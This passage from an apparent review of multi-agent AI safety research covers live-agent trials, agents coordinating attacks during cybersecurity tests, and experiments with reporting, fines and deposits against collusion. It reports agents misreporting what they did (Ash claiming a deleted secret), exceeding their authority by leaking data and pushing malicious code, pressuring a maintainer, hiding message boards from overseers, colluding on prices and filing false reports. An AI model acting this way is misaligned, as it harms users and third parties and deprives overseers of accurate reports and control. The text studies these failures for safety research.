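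This is a plausible way to lose a safety habit, but it doesn't make the loss inevitable. The proof assumes that a behaviour tends to become less likely whenever it and anything similar are missing from the samples, which is much of what needs to be proved. Common habits also seem fairly secure, judging by the table. Wang and colleagues use a theorem from information theory to show that an isolated society can't gain information about human values, but the theorem allows the amount to stay the same. Their measure also counts lost variety as lost safety, so agents that always gave the same harmless answer would seem to be getting less safe.

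One of their own remedies weakens the claim further. They suggest periodically comparing the agents with the original model and undoing changes that have gone too far. A program could do this without new information from people, so even an isolated society might limit the damage. It would probably learn more slowly, because the program would also undo some useful changes.

Moltbook can't test the theory. The site isn't isolated, because owners can read their agents' posts and correct them at any time. Posting also doesn't retrain the underlying models in the way the proof requires. Ash could edit its own memory files, but its model stayed the same.

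The researchers also ran a more relevant experiment with Qwen3-8B, a small open model. In the first version, one agent wrote questions and another was retrained on its answers to them. In the second, agents talked to each other and saved summaries in memory. After 20 rounds, both groups were easier to provoke into harmful answers and did worse on a test of truthfulness. In the first version, the average harm score rose from 3.6 to 4.1 on a 1-to-5 scale.

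The experiment supports the claim that safety can erode, at least in a model that already scored badly at the start. But it had no comparison group trained for just as long with human correction, so the decline might have come from further training of any kind and had little to do with isolation.

### Two weeks with live agents

Shapira and colleagues had the kind of records that are missing from Moltbook. In February 2026 they set up agents with email accounts, lasting memory, a shared chat service and control of their own virtual computers. The agents Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn ran on Kimi K2.5, and Doug and Mira ran on Claude Opus 4.6. Twenty AI researchers then spent two weeks interacting with them, often trying to make them fail.

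The agents often obeyed people who had no authority over them. Ash gave a stranger a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to that person, and Jarvis revealed its owner's bank details. Agents also misreported what they had done. A researcher asked Ash to delete an email containing a secret, but Ash had no tool for deleting it. With the researcher's approval, Ash wiped its own email set-up instead. It then reported that the secret was gone, but the email was still in the online mailbox, and the owner had to reinstall the software.

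After Ash described this episode on Moltbook, an agent outside the laboratory put Ash on a list of "arrests" for deleting confidential information without permission, which the outside agent called credential theft. But the person who had shared the secret had asked for the deletion, and the email still existed. Agents that sanction each other based on public posts can therefore punish an agent for a wrong it did not commit.

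Contact between agents spread both useful and harmful information. An agent named Doug taught another, Mira, how to download research papers, and the two worked out together why the method failed on Mira's computer. After a researcher corrupted a set of rules that a third agent, Ash, followed, Ash removed people from a chat server, tried to persuade another agent to shut down, and shared the rules with others without being asked.

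Agreement between agents could also be misleading. Two agents, Doug and Mira, both rejected a message from someone pretending to be their owner, and Mira praised Doug for catching it too. Both had relied on the same weak identity check, so their agreement added little. In other tests, an agent refused every request to pass malicious instructions on to other agents.

The researchers looked for failures and didn't record every attempt that didn't produce one, so their cases can't show how often agents fail. They also gave several people access to agents whose software is meant for one user, which the software's security guidance advises against. Most of the harm came from one person manipulating one agent, so the study is better evidence about the risks of giving people access carelessly than about groups.

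People also initiated most of what the agents did. The agents rarely used their ability to act unprompted, even when told to be autonomous. Early on, an owner shut down Flux because it seemed trapped in an endless conversation with another agent, but a person had been prompting the two agents every few messages. If owners can mistake prompted behaviour for autonomous behaviour, outside readers of Moltbook probably will too.

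### Attacks during testing

In some recent incidents, agents coordinated without being asked to. Anderson describes how OpenAI's agents, while taking cybersecurity tests, found a way to leave each other messages and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. They shared techniques and began calling themselves a "swarm". OpenAI once cleared their message board without realising what it was, and the agents eventually set it up again. There is no public evidence that any agent tried to report or stop the attack.

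OpenAI had switched off its monitoring for these tests and used models that were less likely to refuse hacking tasks, so we can infer little from the incident about how often agents would do this in ordinary use. Sharing techniques may have let some agents succeed where they would have failed alone, but there is no comparison with the same agents working without a message board. In a separate test by Anthropic, however, coordinated agents found about as many software vulnerabilities as independent ones that processed the same amount of text.

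Anderson argues that groups of rogue agents will tend to have more ambitious goals than individual agents, because an agent that can't reach its goal alone has the most reason to recruit others. This is reasonable, but the incident only partly supports it. The agents seem to have sought each other out mainly after getting stuck, yet they remained interested only in the answers to their tests. In September 2026, collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* reported that agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's had also shared answers on a public wiki.

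People can also organise such a group of agents on purpose. Anderson describes a case that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which a hacking group used a team of Claude agents for espionage. Anthropic's monitoring failed because the harm was spread across the team. More loyal agents would not have helped the victims, because these agents were already serving the people who ran them.

In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. It also used fake accounts to pressure the volunteer who maintained the project. Anderson adds that copies of the model coordinated across separate test runs through public code repositories and used accounts that other copies had created. The institute found no resulting harm. The testers had turned off the model's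 cybersecurity safeguards, as in OpenAI's tests, and had also given it internet access.

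## Tests of rules, reporting and sanctions among agents

An operator could let agents report each other for lying or colluding, because they see far more of each other's behaviour than a human supervisor can. But a report can also eliminate a competitor, so a dishonest agent has a reason to accuse honest ones. Researchers have tested reporting, fines and several other remedies on groups of agents, and some of the obvious ones worked badly.

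### False reports

In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) let agents report each other in three simulated environments with rules adapted from real policies.

| Environment | What the agents want | Source of the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Social media | Votes from 64 simulated users for posts advertising a product | Meta's advertising standards |
| Chatbots | To beat a rival's answer in a vote by 5 simulated users | OpenAI's usage policies and terms |
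| Fishing | A large catch from a shared lake | A United Nations code for responsible fishing |

Each simulation lasted 15 rounds, and half the agents were good and half were bad. The researchers made bad agents either by training a model on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to these environments, or by prompting a model to win at all costs. Some prompts also hinted that the agent could misuse reports, or openly told it to. Every agent's instructions included the rules.

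In the simplest scheme, any report removed the accused agent for the rest of the simulation. With trained bad agents, the social media and chatbot environments lost good agents nearly as fast as bad ones. The bad agents filed many false reports, though they had not been trained to. Only bad agents wrote in their reasoning about using reports to eliminate competitors.

The trained agents seem to have lied when lying benefited them. On social media, an agent benefits when any rival is removed, honest or not, but on the lake it benefits most when whoever is overfishing is removed. The trained bad agents' reports on the lake were mostly accurate. Agents prompted to win by any means, however, made so many false reports there that most of the agents were gone within three rounds.

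One remedy is to check reports before acting on them. Ye and Steinhardt had a very small language model check the accused agent's recent actions and remove the agent only if the violation was clear. This helped in nearly every case, but an agent whose false report was rejected could file another in the next round. A harsher version also removed the reporter whenever the checker rejected a report. That stops repeated lying, but an honest agent that makes one mistake, or whose accurate report the checker wrongly rejects, receives the same penalty as a habitual liar.

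### Scoring the reporters

Ye and Steinhardt then gave each agent a reliability score based on its record,

ρ = (2 + *v*) / (3 + *v* + *f*),

where *v* is the number of its reports that the checker has confirmed and *f* the number it has rejected. A new agent starts at 2/3. When it reports another agent, its score is added to a running total against the accused. Once that total reaches 2/3, the checker investigates, the total returns to zero and the scores of everyone who contributed are updated. A newcomer can therefore trigger an investigation with one report, while an agent whose score has dropped to 0.3 must file three or find others who agree.

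A dishonest agent can get round this by mixing true reports with false ones. If half its reports are true, its score settles at about 0.5, and every second report still triggers an investigation. Ye and Steinhardt's solution was to make each false report cost more than the one before:

ρ = (2 + *v*) / [3 + *v* + *k*(1 + 2 + … + *f*)].

When *k* is 3, the first false report counts as 3, the second as 6 and the third as 9. The table shows an agent whose reports are half true and half false.

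| Confirmed and rejected reports | Equal weight | Each rejection counts as 3 | Escalating weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 1 of each | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| 5 of each | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.13 |
| 50 of each | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.01 |

By the last row, the agent would need about 50 reports against the same target to trigger one investigation under the escalating scheme. A false report never removes the agent that filed it, but the agent gradually loses influence.

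An honest agent can recover from a mistake, though slowly. One false report halves a newcomer's score from 0.67 to 0.33, and the agent needs six confirmed reports to restore it. After two false reports, it needs 18. Over time, the formula also becomes unfair to careful agents that report often. An agent that was right 95 per cent of the time would have a score of about 0.54 after 200 reports and 0.20 after 1,000, because the penalties keep growing. A 15-round simulation is too short to reveal this problem, which an operator might fix by letting old mistakes expire.

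### How well the schemes worked

Ye and Steinhardt's best scheme caught the same share of rule-breakers as the simplest one but removed about half as many innocent agents, meaning those that broke no rule during the whole simulation.

The next table compares the schemes on a score that is 1 when a scheme removes agents at random and higher when it singles out rule-breakers. For each environment, it gives results for trained bad agents and for agents told to misuse reports.

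| Scheme | Social, trained | Social, told | Chatbot, trained | Chatbot, told | Fishing, trained | Fishing, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove anyone reported | 1.33 | 0.91 | 1.10 | 0.74 | 3.14 | 0.92 |
| Check first | 1.89 | 1.34 | 1.89 | 1.36 | 3.76 | 0.92 |
| Check, and remove false reporters | 1.95 | 3.00 | 0.72 | 6.83 | 4.23 | 2.45 |
| Reliability score | 2.30 | 1.63 | 1.41 | 1.62 | 7.65 | 1.56 |
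| Reliability score, escalating | 2.76 | 1.94 | 2.39 | 1.83 | 4.47 | 2.23 |

Removing false reporters worked best against agents that had been told to lie, because they lied so often that they were soon removed. Against trained bad agents in the chatbot environment, it did worse than removing agents at random. The escalating score came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations of environment and bad agent, so it is the safer choice for an operator who doesn't know what kind of bad agents to expect.

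It also used less computing for checks than checking every report in 8 of the 12 combinations, because reports from unreliable agents rarely reached the checker. Across all 12, the amount of computing ranged from 37 per cent less to 71 per cent more.

A scheme that removes very few agents can score well if it chooses them accurately, even if it misses most of the bad ones. The escalating scheme was sometimes slow to remove rule-breakers. The proportion of removals that are wrongful also depends on how many agents are bad. A scheme that catches 80 per cent of bad agents and wrongly removes 20 per cent of good ones would remove 40 bad agents and 10 good ones from an evenly split group of 100. If only 5 of the 100 were bad, the same rates would remove 4 bad agents and 19 good ones. Fewer bad agents would probably file fewer false reports, so the error rate should fall, but Ye and Steinhardt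 tested only even splits.

Removed agents also couldn't come back. On an open platform, the owner of a discredited agent might register it again under a new name and get a fresh score of 2/3.

### A published ladder of penalties

*Institutional AI* tested penalties that didn't depend on reports from other agents. It used a market where two sellers can collude by each taking one product. In the earlier experiment it repeats, each product's price is 100 minus half the number of units on sale. For example, the first seller might make product A for 40 a unit and product B for 50, while the second has the opposite costs. If they compete, each makes about 47 units of its cheaper product and 27 of the other, and both products sell for about 63. If they divide the market, each makes 60 units of only its cheaper product, the price rises to 70, and each seller's profit rises from about 1,444 to 1,800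 a round.

The researchers compared three conditions: no rule, a rule in the agents' prompts against collusion, and an enforced rule. For the enforced rule, the software published a *governance graph* before the first round, listing the positions a seller can be in and the events that move it between them.

1. An *active* seller trades normally.
2. If a monitoring program detects signs of collusion, such as each seller concentrating on one product, the seller gets a *warning*.
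3. If the signs continue, it is *fined* 35 per cent of the round's profit, then 75, then 100, with a minimum of 200.
4. As a last resort, it is *suspended* and can't produce anything for a few rounds.

Warnings and suspensions expire, and a seller that competes properly for two rounds can earn credits that reduce its fines. A second program applies the penalties. It can take only the steps listed in the graph, and it records each one in a permanent log. The graph includes several ways for sellers to return to good standing, but no way to appeal a mistaken penalty.

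The penalties deter collusion if

*pS* ≥ Δπ,

where *p* is the probability of being penalised, *S* the expected penalty and Δπ the extra profit from colluding. In the example, Δπ is about 356. A fine of 35 per cent of 1,800 is 630, so it would have to follow at least 57 per cent of the time. A fine of 100 per cent would need to follow only 20 per cent of the time.

The researchers ran each condition 90 times, using GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, alone and in mixed pairs.

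| Condition | Runs with severe collusion | Average collusion level (0 to 4) | Average total profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 50% | 3.10 | 79,829 |
| Rule in the prompt | 44.4% | 3.02 | 76,711 |
| Enforced rule | 5.6% | 1.82 | 66,815 |

Enforcement reduced collusion in all six combinations of models. The software took action in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 427 fines, 303 warnings and 12 suspensions. Sellers evidently had to experience the penalties, since publishing them in advance rarely kept sellers from incurring them.

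The results leave some doubt about how much buyers gained. The monitoring program checked for concentration on one product, and the researchers measured collusion by the same kind of concentration. If each seller made 30 units of each product, the price would be 70, the same as when they divide the market, but the collusion level would be 0 because neither seller specialises. One of the program's alarms detects sellers whose output stays too similar, so it might catch this, but the main measure of success would not. The fall in profit is some evidence that competition improved, though part of the fall comes from the fines.

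### When a written rule is enough

The rule in the prompt had little effect on average. It reduced Grok-4 Fast's collusion level from 3.20 to 2.40 but raised GPT-5 Mini's from 2.93 to 3.60. The GPT-5 Mini result seems to contradict the earlier pricing experiment, in which GPT-5 Mini sellers charged barely more than cost after being told to avoid collusion.

One possible explanation is that the pricing agents could tell what the instruction required. An agent that sets prices can avoid collusion by charging less. But a seller that makes one product more cheaply has a legitimate reason to make more of it, and a general ban on dividing the market doesn't specify how much is too much. Under the enforced rule, sellers received a notice every round with their current status, the behaviour being monitored and advice on how to recover. These notices may have helped as much as the fines did, and the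 experiment doesn't separate their effects.

Cahyono did separate them, by fining agents for accepting each other's unchecked work, with and without a message naming the violation.

| Model | Collusion without a fine | Unexplained fine | Fine with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 83% | 66% | 19% |
| DeepSeek | 100% | 100% | 82% |
| Gemini | 100% | 98% | 86% |

The fine cancelled the reward for a correct verdict, so an agent optimising only its own score couldn't gain by accepting. DeepSeek and Gemini still usually accepted, even with the explanation. Repairing the channel, which let the agents follow the rule, worked better than either kind of fine.

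### Deposits and an independent seller

A fine doesn't work against an agent that has no money or has already left the market. An *honesty deposit* avoids this problem because each agent pays in advance and loses the money if caught colluding. Cahyono cites *Breaking the secret* (Liu and colleagues, 2026), an experiment in which such deposits reduced collusion among *embodied* agents, which act through a physical or simulated body.

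The size of the deposit depends on how accurate the detection is. Suppose colluding brings a seller an extra 10 dollars, and the operator catches a colluder with probability *p* but wrongly accuses an honest seller with probability *q*. A deposit *D* deters collusion if

(*p* − *q*)*D* > 10.

If the operator catches 25 per cent of colluders and wrongly accuses 2 per cent of honest sellers, the deposit must exceed about 43 dollars, and an honest seller can expect to lose about 90 cents. If it wrongly accuses 10 per cent instead, the deposit must exceed 67 dollars and the expected loss is nearly 7 dollars. Poor detection therefore makes deposits larger and less fair, and a large deposit may keep small sellers out of the market.

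Collina and colleagues proved that one seller with a no-regret pricing strategy can break up collusion among the rest. A regulator or consumer group could therefore enter such a seller in the market without having to detect collusion or accuse anyone of it. The seller needn't lose money, since a no-regret strategy by definition earns nearly as much as the best fixed price would.

The proof gives its weakest guarantee when there are few sellers, which is also when collusion is easiest. It caps the average winning price at a third of the maximum with ten sellers, but at 70 per cent with three and 85 per cent with two. A cartel of language-model agents might also detect the newcomer and adapt, which could keep prices high.

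### Fixing teams with a shared goal

Agents that want the same result need a different kind of help. Anthropic's *The political economy of multi-agent governance* (2026), by Hall, Wang and colleagues, applies ideas from research on human government to five collective failures:

- **Tragedy of the commons:** agents use up a shared resource.
- **Rule proliferation:** rules pile up until they get in the way of the work.
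- **Coordination failure:** agents make choices that don't fit together.
- **Information cascade:** agents copy earlier choices instead of using their own evidence.
- **Free-riding:** agents leave the work to others.

The researchers had seen four of the five failures in Anthropic's own systems, where teams range from a few agents to thousands. They reproduced the failures under controlled conditions and tested changes to the agents' rules, procedures and incentives. They are optimistic that such changes can fix some of the problems, "at least in the short run", and describe their results as an early hint of which human institutions will suit agents.

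In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) built four environments in which simulated users shared something through their agents, such as a budget or a group food order. In all four, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone, and the right fix for this depended on the task.

When the agents shared a budget, a team leader and clearly stated priorities improved the results, much as good leaders had on the fishing lake. For food orders, the researchers stopped agents from ordering until they had read their messages. This fixed more failed orders than simply rerunning them, so the improvement wasn't just luck on a second attempt. An operator who responded to every failure by adding a leader, a list of priorities and a compulsory step would risk the rule proliferation that Anthropic describes.

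### Better institutions or better agents?

Some researchers see these results as a reason to focus less on individual models and more on the rules around them. In *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, a position paper presented at a 2026 workshop of the ICML machine-learning conference, Guzman Piedrahita, Jin and colleagues argue that well-aligned agents can still ruin a shared resource. They compare this with human societies, which have long used sanctions and other institutions to align private interests with the common good.

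*Artificial Institutions* (2026) supports this view with an experiment in which different rules changed a group's results even though the agents' preferences, payoff instructions and identities stayed the same. The framework behind *Institutional AI* goes further and makes changing the agents' payoffs the main goal of alignment. This approach has practical appeal because an operator can inspect and revise a published set of rules but can't easily inspect a model's preferences.

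The opposing view is that rules work only if agents are disposed to respond to them. The position paper *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (2026) cites *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*, which calls for *prosocial* agents, meaning agents that care about others' welfare. An earlier public goods experiment by two of the position paper's authors fits this view. Ordinary models mostly chose the group whose members could punish free-riders, while most reasoning models stayed out of it, which suggests that an institution won't restrain the agents that most need it if they can opt out.

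The deeper disagreement is over whether operators can count on agents to follow incentives. The case for *Institutional AI* depends on agents doing this even if they have no principles. The sellers in its own tests mostly did, but in Cahyono's game, DeepSeek and Gemini kept accepting unverified work when this was no longer profitable. Even a well-calculated penalty won't deter agents that don't respond to incentives.

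*Institutional Red-Teaming* (2026) offers a way to measure how much depends on each. It changes only the rule and compares language-model agents with a reference group that picks the safest equilibrium the rule allows, apart from occasional random errors. The *institutional alignment gap* is

IAG = UR(agents) − UR(reference),

where UR is the share of cases that end in an unsafe equilibrium. If the agents reach one 60 per cent of the time and the reference group 20 per cent, the gap is 0.4. The rule allowed something better and the agents didn't choose it, so the designer should look at the agents. If both reach one 60 per cent of the time, the gap is zero and the rule itself is the more likely problem.

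Ye and Steinhardt's results suggest that good rules and good agents are both necessary. Removing false reporters scored 6.83 against one kind of bad agent and 0.72 against another in the same environment, so a designer can't judge a rule without knowing something about the agents. But good agents couldn't protect themselves under the simplest scheme, however honestly they behaved. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute argues that agents need both *normative competence*, the ability to predict a community's changing norms and act on them, and digital institutions that support it. This seems the most promising answer to cases like the divided market, where an agent may be willing to obey a rule but not know what it requires.

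### Who checks the enforcer

An enforcer can make mistakes or favour its friends. Axelrod's metanorm punished lax enforcers, but that leaves the question of who enforces the metanorm. Ye and Steinhardt relied entirely on a small language model in their schemes. A clever agent might learn to fool it, but they didn't test attacks on it.

*Institutional AI* makes the enforcer easier to audit. The monitoring program uses fixed thresholds instead of a language model, and the log includes a digital fingerprint of the published rules, so an auditor could detect any later change to them. The auditor could confirm that each fine followed the rules but not that the rules were fair, and the platform's owner still chooses the thresholds.

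Appeals would protect agents, and the people they work for, from some mistakes. Suppose a platform removes 40 bad agents and 10 good ones, and all 50 appeal. A reviewer who is right nine times out of ten would restore 9 of the good agents and 4 of the bad ones. That is probably a good trade-off if each agent represents a small business, but less so if the bad agents are running scams.

The people whom the agents harm had even less protection in these tests. Simulated readers of deceptive advertisements could vote for other posts but couldn't report the advertiser. The divided market represented buyers only as a price formula. All the reports came from the accused's competitors, who had the strongest motive to lie. Readers have less reason to make false accusations, so letting them report might improve the evidence. Reader reports wouldn't be enough on their own, because people often don't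 know they have lost anything, as Anthropic's employees didn't when weaker agents bargained for them.

*Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) sets out seven principles for such institutions and calls for people with legitimate authority to decide the institutions' goals and the risks they may take. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues likewise want people to have a say in these institutions' values for as long as people bear the consequences, even if AI systems eventually design and run them. Neither demand specifies which people should decide. A platform's owner, its sellers and their customers could all claim that right, and they would choose different rules about prices.

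In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) expect a large, unplanned economy of AI agents to emerge, closely connected to the human one. They discuss auctions as a way to divide resources fairly among agents, but warn that such an economy could worsen inequality. In *Who governs the swarm?*, Baronchelli (2026) predicts that a few platforms will each govern their own agents strictly, with nobody able to settle disputes between them. He asks whether a person harmed by many agents at once could reach anyone with the power to put it right. For example, if agents on two platforms learned to match each other's prices, a buyer might find nobody able to help, even if both platforms had enforced all their own rules.
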